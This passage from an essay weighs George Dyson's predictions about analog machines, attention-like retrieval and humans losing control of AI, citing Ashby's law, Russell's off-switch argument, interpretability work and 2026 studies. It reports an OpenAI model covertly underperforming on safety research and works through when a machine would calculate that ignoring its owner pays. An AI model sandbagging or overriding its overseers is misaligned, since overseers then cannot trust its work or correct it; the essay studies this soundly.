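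This works only if a given weight does the same thing in every copy. That is true of digital machines, but not of an analog machine that has learned to exploit the quirks of its own circuits. Hinton calls such a machine's knowledge "mortal". *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his 2022 explanation that the learned values are useful only on that particular piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware". A newer analog machine can learn by imitating the old one's outputs, but Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls this "a slow and painful process".

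The IBM and Micron chip partly avoids this problem. Its cells use 16 standard levels, so the engineers could train a network elsewhere and copy it onto the chip, with some loss of accuracy. Using standard levels gives up some of the continuous variation that Dyson valued.

The remaining advantage of analog machines is energy efficiency. The brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb. According to notes by justunsix in *Frontiers of AI*, Hinton concluded at a 2025 talk in Toronto that digital computing is preferable if the energy is available. So far companies have been willing to pay for it. If electricity became the main limit on AI, analog chips would look more attractive, at least for running models after training.

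### Connections in place of rules

The weak version has held up better. Dyson was willing to call digital machines analog, but a fluent machine built by writing down the rules of grammar and logic would still have counted against his claim, because its ability would have been in its code. Many researchers tried to build one this way for decades, and Hinton told Mounk that it "did not work very well". Mounk gave the order of adjectives as an example. English speakers say "the little warm red house", and ChatGPT does the same because of its weights, although nobody gave it a rule about size, warmth and colour.

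A passage in *The Third Law* comes even closer to describing a language model. Dyson wrote that to capture the meaning of everything people know, one would scan every book, collect every email and then compile a weighted map of "how everything connects". These ingredients closely resemble those of a language model, although he seems to have had search engines in mind. He also expected the map to develop as people asked questions, whereas training builds a language model's weights before most users see it.

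A neural network's weights are discrete numbers, and they can be very coarse. In the model that Abreu and colleagues put on Loihi 2, the main weights take only three values, one positive, one negative and zero. It averaged 39.6 percent on six language tests, compared with 41.1 percent for a conventional model of the same size. If a network can perform almost as well with only three values for its main weights, continuous quantities can't be what makes it work. Training does need values that are closer to continuous, because it improves a network through very small changes.

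Discrete symbols also matter to how these models reason. Hinton says that a model thinks by predicting words, looking back at them and predicting more, so the text serves as a scratch pad. Between the words there are only the activations of simulated neurons, with no hidden language of logic. Dyson was right about this part of the process, but the scratch pad is a string of symbols.

Language models clearly fit only one of the meanings Hillis separated, that procedure lies in structure. The outcome Dyson forecast was partly borne out, but he deserves only modest credit for foresight, because by 2015 neural networks had already overtaken hand-designed programs at recognising images. The mechanism he forecast was not borne out. In 2019 he said of the new analog computers that "nobody's organizing it; it's just happening", but companies organised the building of language models at great expense.

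Searches turned up no public comment by Dyson on language models since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It is unclear whether he would count them as the analog machines he expected or as more of the digital cleverness he dismissed.

### Addressing by template

In his 2012 talk on self-replicating code, Dyson said, "We're starting to address code by template, rather than by numerical location". This brief remark now looks prescient. An ordinary computer finds an item in memory by its numerical address, whereas a biological molecule drifts around until it meets a partner that fits.

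Language models do something similar in a step called attention, which allows a model to use earlier parts of a text. For the token it is working on, the model calculates a list of numbers called a query. Each token in the text so far has a key, which the model compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The calculation is

*s*<sub>i</sub> = *q* · *k*<sub>i</sub> / √*d*

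*a*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*s*<sub>j</sub></sup>

output = Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub> *v*<sub>i</sub>

where *q* is the query, *k*<sub>i</sub> and *v*<sub>i</sub> are the key and value of token *i*, and *d* is the length of the query. The score *s*<sub>i</sub> is high when the query and key match well. If three tokens score 4, 1 and 0, their shares *a*<sub>i</sub> are about 94, 5 and 2 percent, so the output comes almost entirely from the first. The model has found what it needed by its content.

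It is generous to say that Dyson predicted attention. He was talking about code, whereas attention retrieves information about text, and he didn't explain how template addressing would work. Researchers had also already spent decades studying memories that retrieve by content. And the chip that runs the attention step still fetches every key and value by its numerical location. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) presents a hardware design that would come closer to Dyson's picture. Its analog circuits store the tokens and compare them all with the query at once, though imperfections in the circuits cause problems. Dyson's remark is too vague to score on either outcome or mechanism.

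### Deterministic machines and mathematical proofs

In 2015, Dyson wrote that "no individual, deterministic machine" would "ever think in the sense that we think." A deterministic machine always does the same thing from the same starting point. He argued that creative thinking requires machines that learn, make mistakes and sometimes abandon logic. He made an exception for "non-deterministic networks of deterministic machines", and said there was already at least one proof that such networks can learn to think. He presumably meant the brain.

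Mathematics is a good test because a proof needs both creativity and logic, and it is hard to deny that two OpenAI results from late 2026 were creative. In late November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which sets how fast computers can multiply very large grids of numbers, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

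It does not refute Dyson, however, because of his exception. Large models run on many digital chips at once, they learned their abilities, and they make mistakes and abandon approaches that fail. Software usually picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities the model gives.

But the randomness usually comes from a program that turns a starting number into a long sequence that only looks random. Given the same starting number and the same order of arithmetic, an individual, deterministic digital computer with enough memory could repeat the whole calculation, though far more slowly, and write the same proof word for word. Either that machine thinks, and Dyson was wrong, or it produces the proof without thinking "in the sense that we think", and no proof could ever show that he was wrong. Dyson never said whether writing such a proof would count as thinking, so his claim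 is too vague to score.

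## Machines that people can neither understand nor control

A machine can escape its makers' control without thinking "in the sense that we think." Dyson considered this the greater danger, and in *The Third Law* he based his case on three laws of artificial intelligence.

### The three laws

One of Dyson's three laws, taken from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Another, from von Neumann, is that a complex system is its own simplest description, so the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself. The third, Dyson's own, is that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand.

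The two halves of the third law are one claim stated twice. Let *U* mean that people can understand a system, and *I* that it behaves intelligently. The halves are then

*U* → not *I*

*I* → not *U*

Both rule out the same single case, a system that is intelligent and that people can understand.

Dyson asserts this without proving it. He had used nearly the same words in a short story, *Engineers' Dreams* (Dyson, 2008), about an elderly engineer who looks after Google's data centres. In the story, the claim comes directly after Ashby's law, and Dyson calls it "the paradox of artificial intelligence". By 2019 he was calling it a law but had added no argument for it.

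Von Neumann's law suggests one reason that people might be unable to understand an intelligent machine. If an intelligent system has no description shorter than itself, nobody can hold a complete description of it in their head. But understanding rarely requires a complete description. For example, a mechanic understands an engine without knowing where every molecule of fuel is.

Dyson never defined "understand", but he gave a hint in the story, where he wrote that an air-defence system with a million lines of code was near the limit of what anyone could predict from one cycle to the next. If understanding means prediction, the law covers machines that few people would call mysterious. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, its engineers knew how it chose its moves but could not have predicted them. Whether Deep Blue breaks the third law depends on what "understand"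 and "intelligently" mean, so the law is too vague to score.

### What Ashby proved

Dyson's version of Ashby's law differs slightly from the original. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described control as a game in which a disturbance occurs, the controller detects it and picks a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. He assumed that if the controller always gave the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes.

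Suppose there are six possible disturbances and two responses. Each response can turn only one disturbance into any given outcome, so the controller can bring at most two of the six to the same outcome. At least three different outcomes therefore remain, however well it plays. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

To guarantee a single outcome, this controller would need six responses.

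The law sets a minimum on how many different responses a controller needs, but it doesn't require the controller to be as complex as the thing it controls. Fewer responses are enough when one response deals with many disturbances. Ashby's example was flypaper, which keeps down the number of flies in a room without tracking any of them. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the similar example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment by moving at random, either faster or slower. An off switch works on the same principle, because it stops a machine whatever the machine was doing. Psych Safety's guide to *An Introduction to Cybernetics* points out that Ashby also considered systems that people have to regulate even though they are too large for anyone to know completely.

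Another of Ashby's results supports Dyson better. A controller that gets information about disturbances only from the errors they cause can never be perfect, because the better it works, the less information it gets. A company that corrects a model's faults only after users report them has the same limitation.

### Building without understanding

Dyson saw that his third law might comfort people, since it seems to imply that nobody will build an intelligent machine until somebody understands intelligence. So he pointed out a loophole: "It is entirely possible to build something without understanding it." He added that no amount of supervision by programmers could ever close the loophole. Alan Turing had already written in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

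The people who build language models agree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that outsiders are right to be concerned when they learn that AI companies do not understand how their own systems work. Engineers can list every multiplication a model performs, but they usually can't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

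Interpretability researchers try to work out how models reach their answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute, whose units often correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced how those units influenced one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, units for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that they had found a real step in its reasoning.

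The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model did. They chose the prompts, so this does not mean they could explain a quarter of the model's behavior. Still, it shows that people can come to understand some of an intelligent system after building it.

Dyson's loophole was that people could build a working brain without fully understanding one. His forecast of the outcome has held up, but he did not say how people would do it, so the mechanism is too vague to score.

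### Can anyone prove that an AI is good?

Dyson drew a stronger conclusion from the loophole: "Provably 'good' AI is a myth." He wrote that people's relationship with true AI would "always be a matter of faith, not proof". His essay appeared in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection that Brockman edited, alongside a chapter by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell also feared losing control. He warned that superintelligent machines might have objectives that conflict with ours, and that it might be impossible to talk them out of protecting themselves. But he believed that mathematics could help.

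In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell proposed a machine whose only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences. The machine is uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what the person does, so it has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the machine is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40 percent chance of costing 10. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks, and the person always approves good actions and stops bad ones, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking is therefore the best choice. But if the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the value of asking falls to

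0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

which is less than 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4. A machine that thought its owner a poor enough judge would do better, by its own calculation, to ignore the owner.

Russell acknowledged that his early results were for "a simplified and idealised setting". Real people disagree with one another, and their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. Someone who blunders in a chess game doesn't prefer to lose. In 2020 he told a United Nations summit that current AI frameworks could not yet make AI "good", according to ITU's *Is 'provably beneficial' AI possible?*

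Researchers have proved useful properties of neural networks, but mostly of small networks with narrow tasks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for tiny networks, built like language models, that pick the largest number in a short list. The better they understood how a network worked, the shorter they could make the proof. This supports Dyson's view that understanding and proof go together. Companies still rely on tests and monitoring to argue that large models are safe.

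AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated people for decades, so a shortage of mathematical skill is no longer the main obstacle to proving that a machine is good. Somebody still has to define "good" precisely enough for a proof and describe the world in which the machine will act. As of December 2026, nobody has proved that a general-purpose AI is good, so Dyson was right about the outcome. He was partly right about the reason. Large networks are hard to understand, which is one reason there is no proof, but "good" would be hard to define even if people understood every weight. Dyson was also wrong to treat faith as the only alternative to proof, since people trust aircraft and medicines because of tests, which vary in quality.

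### The traffic map

In *Childhood's End*, Dyson (2019) used a live traffic map to explain how control can arise without a single intelligent machine. Drivers get the map free in exchange for reporting their speed and location. When the map shows slow traffic, they change their routes, which changes the traffic the map shows next. With enough drivers, the map controls the traffic as well as recording it.

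In a simple example, 1,000 drivers can choose between two roads. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, and the back road takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If everyone takes the main road, the journey lasts 20 minutes, and drivers can see on the map that the back road is faster. Without anyone choosing the outcome, drivers switch until 750 are on the main road and 250 are on the back road, when both take 17.5 minutes.

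The traffic has no central plan, but the company did choose to show each driver the fastest route, and drivers respond to that rule. If the company wanted the shortest average journey, it would send only 625 cars down the main road. The average would then fall to about 17.2 minutes, though drivers on the back road would take 18.75.

Dyson thought search engines and social networks worked the same way. A search engine begins by mapping what people mean and ends up influencing it, because people learn from the results. He concluded, "No one is at the controls." He never reconciled this with his later statement in the same essay that "new gatekeepers" ruled more and more of the world because they controlled what information reached people.

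*Analogia* places this change in a history of four epochs, which The Marginalian quotes at length. In the first, people made tools by hand and nature remained in control. The second began with machines that could make other machines, and nature started to come under mechanical control. The third began with digital codes that copied themselves. In the fourth, as Dyson puts it, machines and nature take each other's side, and people are "still in the loop but no longer in control".

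The Marginalian's reviewer loved the book, but Publishers Weekly complained that it offered little evidence for its predictions beyond a sketch of how complex networks, such as an early air-defence system, can develop a logic of their own. The criticism is fair. Dyson also wrote that people who blamed "the algorithm" had failed to notice that no identifiable algorithm was in charge any more. This is wrong about social media feeds, because companies write and adjust the software that ranks the posts.

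### Do feeds steer what people think?

Researchers can test this by changing the ranking. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension reranked some users' feeds, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms either up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

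A larger experiment also suggests that ranking affects polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 adults, four of them designed to reduce polarization, and reports that polarization fell without a loss of engagement. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that in earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, or fewer reshared posts, did not reduce polarized attitudes.

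These experiments may miss much of what Dyson had in mind. They compare people whose feeds have changed with people whose feeds have not, which assumes that the groups don't affect each other. But users read and answer each other's posts, so a change can spread from one group to the other, as *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out. If a ranking changes what everyone writes, an experiment on a small share of users will not detect most of the effect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that, in mathematical models, feedback loops between users and rankings can increase polarization.

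Dyson's claim that such systems come to control thought is partly borne out. Feeds can influence political feelings, but a shift of 2 points is far from control. His account of the mechanism is also partly borne out. The loop he described is real, but Piccardi and colleagues could shift feelings in either direction by reordering posts, and a company that owns a feed can do the same.

### Who is at the controls?

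Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, objected to this way of thinking long before *Childhood's End*. In a 2008 online discussion that Dyson also joined, Lanier said that "pretending that technological change is an autonomous process" makes people stupid (quoted in *What Is the Internet Doing to Our Brains?*, 2008).

AI companies provide evidence for Lanier's side because they decide which models to train and when to release them. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

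However, a developer can control a model's release without controlling what training produces. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the exact cause was still unknown.

An outside review found a similar weakness at Anthropic. The company had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, more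 capable models could raise the risk even if the company's safeguards got no worse.

Dyson's claim that "no one is at the controls" has therefore proved partly right about the outcome, but not about the mechanism in AI models. He expected control to be lost among millions of users following a map, whereas the unintended behaviour OpenAI found arose during training, inside a company that could decide whether to release the result.

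### The reassurance from mathematics

Dyson had once found the unpredictability of software comforting. He said that, for mathematical rather than political reasons, "you can never have a complete digital dictatorship", because nobody can predict what a program will do without running it. The Long Now Foundation quotes this without a source on its page for *No Time Is There* (Dyson, 2013), in the background notes rather than the summary of the talk. The words seem to come from Kevin Kelly's 2012 interview with Dyson for *Wired*.

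In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson summarises Turing's proof as showing that there is "no systematic way to tell, by looking at a code", what it will do. Suppose someone had a checker that could correctly predict whether any program would ever stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite, running forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stopping if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

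People can still predict what particular programs will do, and they can control programs they can't predict. An operator can stop any program after an hour, cut it off from the network, or allow only approved programs to run. A government that controlled every computer could do all this without solving Turing's problem, just as dictators have never needed to predict everything their subjects will do.

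Dyson is right that complete control is impossible if "complete" means that the rulers can foresee what every possible program will do, but this limit would do little to protect people from nearly complete control. No single government or company controls everyone's digital life, as he predicted, though Turing's proof is not the reason.

### "People who don't"

Dyson raised another possible harm in 2008, during a debate about whether Google was making people stupid. He quoted a question he attributed to the writer Nicholas Carr: "What if the cost of machines that think is people who don't?" His answer, quoted in the Institute for the Future of the Book's *kerfluffle at britannica.com*, was "It's a risk." He cited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who warned in 1928 that humans might lose their intelligence as snakes had lost their limbs.

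Two randomized trials from 2026 bear on a much smaller version of this worry, whether students learn less with an AI's help. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) covered courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Final grades in sections with access to an AI tutor were 0.37 standard deviations lower than in other sections of the same course. That is roughly the difference between a student in the middle of the class and one at the 36th percentile.

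Google DeepMind found the opposite in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). Eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there typically gain in a year. Stronger students gained the most. Google was testing its own product. The teachers' role is a plausible explanation for the contrasting results, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to show that it was the cause.

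Grades and test scores are also weak evidence of whether people will stop thinking for themselves over a lifetime of using AI. Even a clear answer would not settle Dyson's claim that "it's a risk", which is too vague to score because something can be a risk whether or not it happens.
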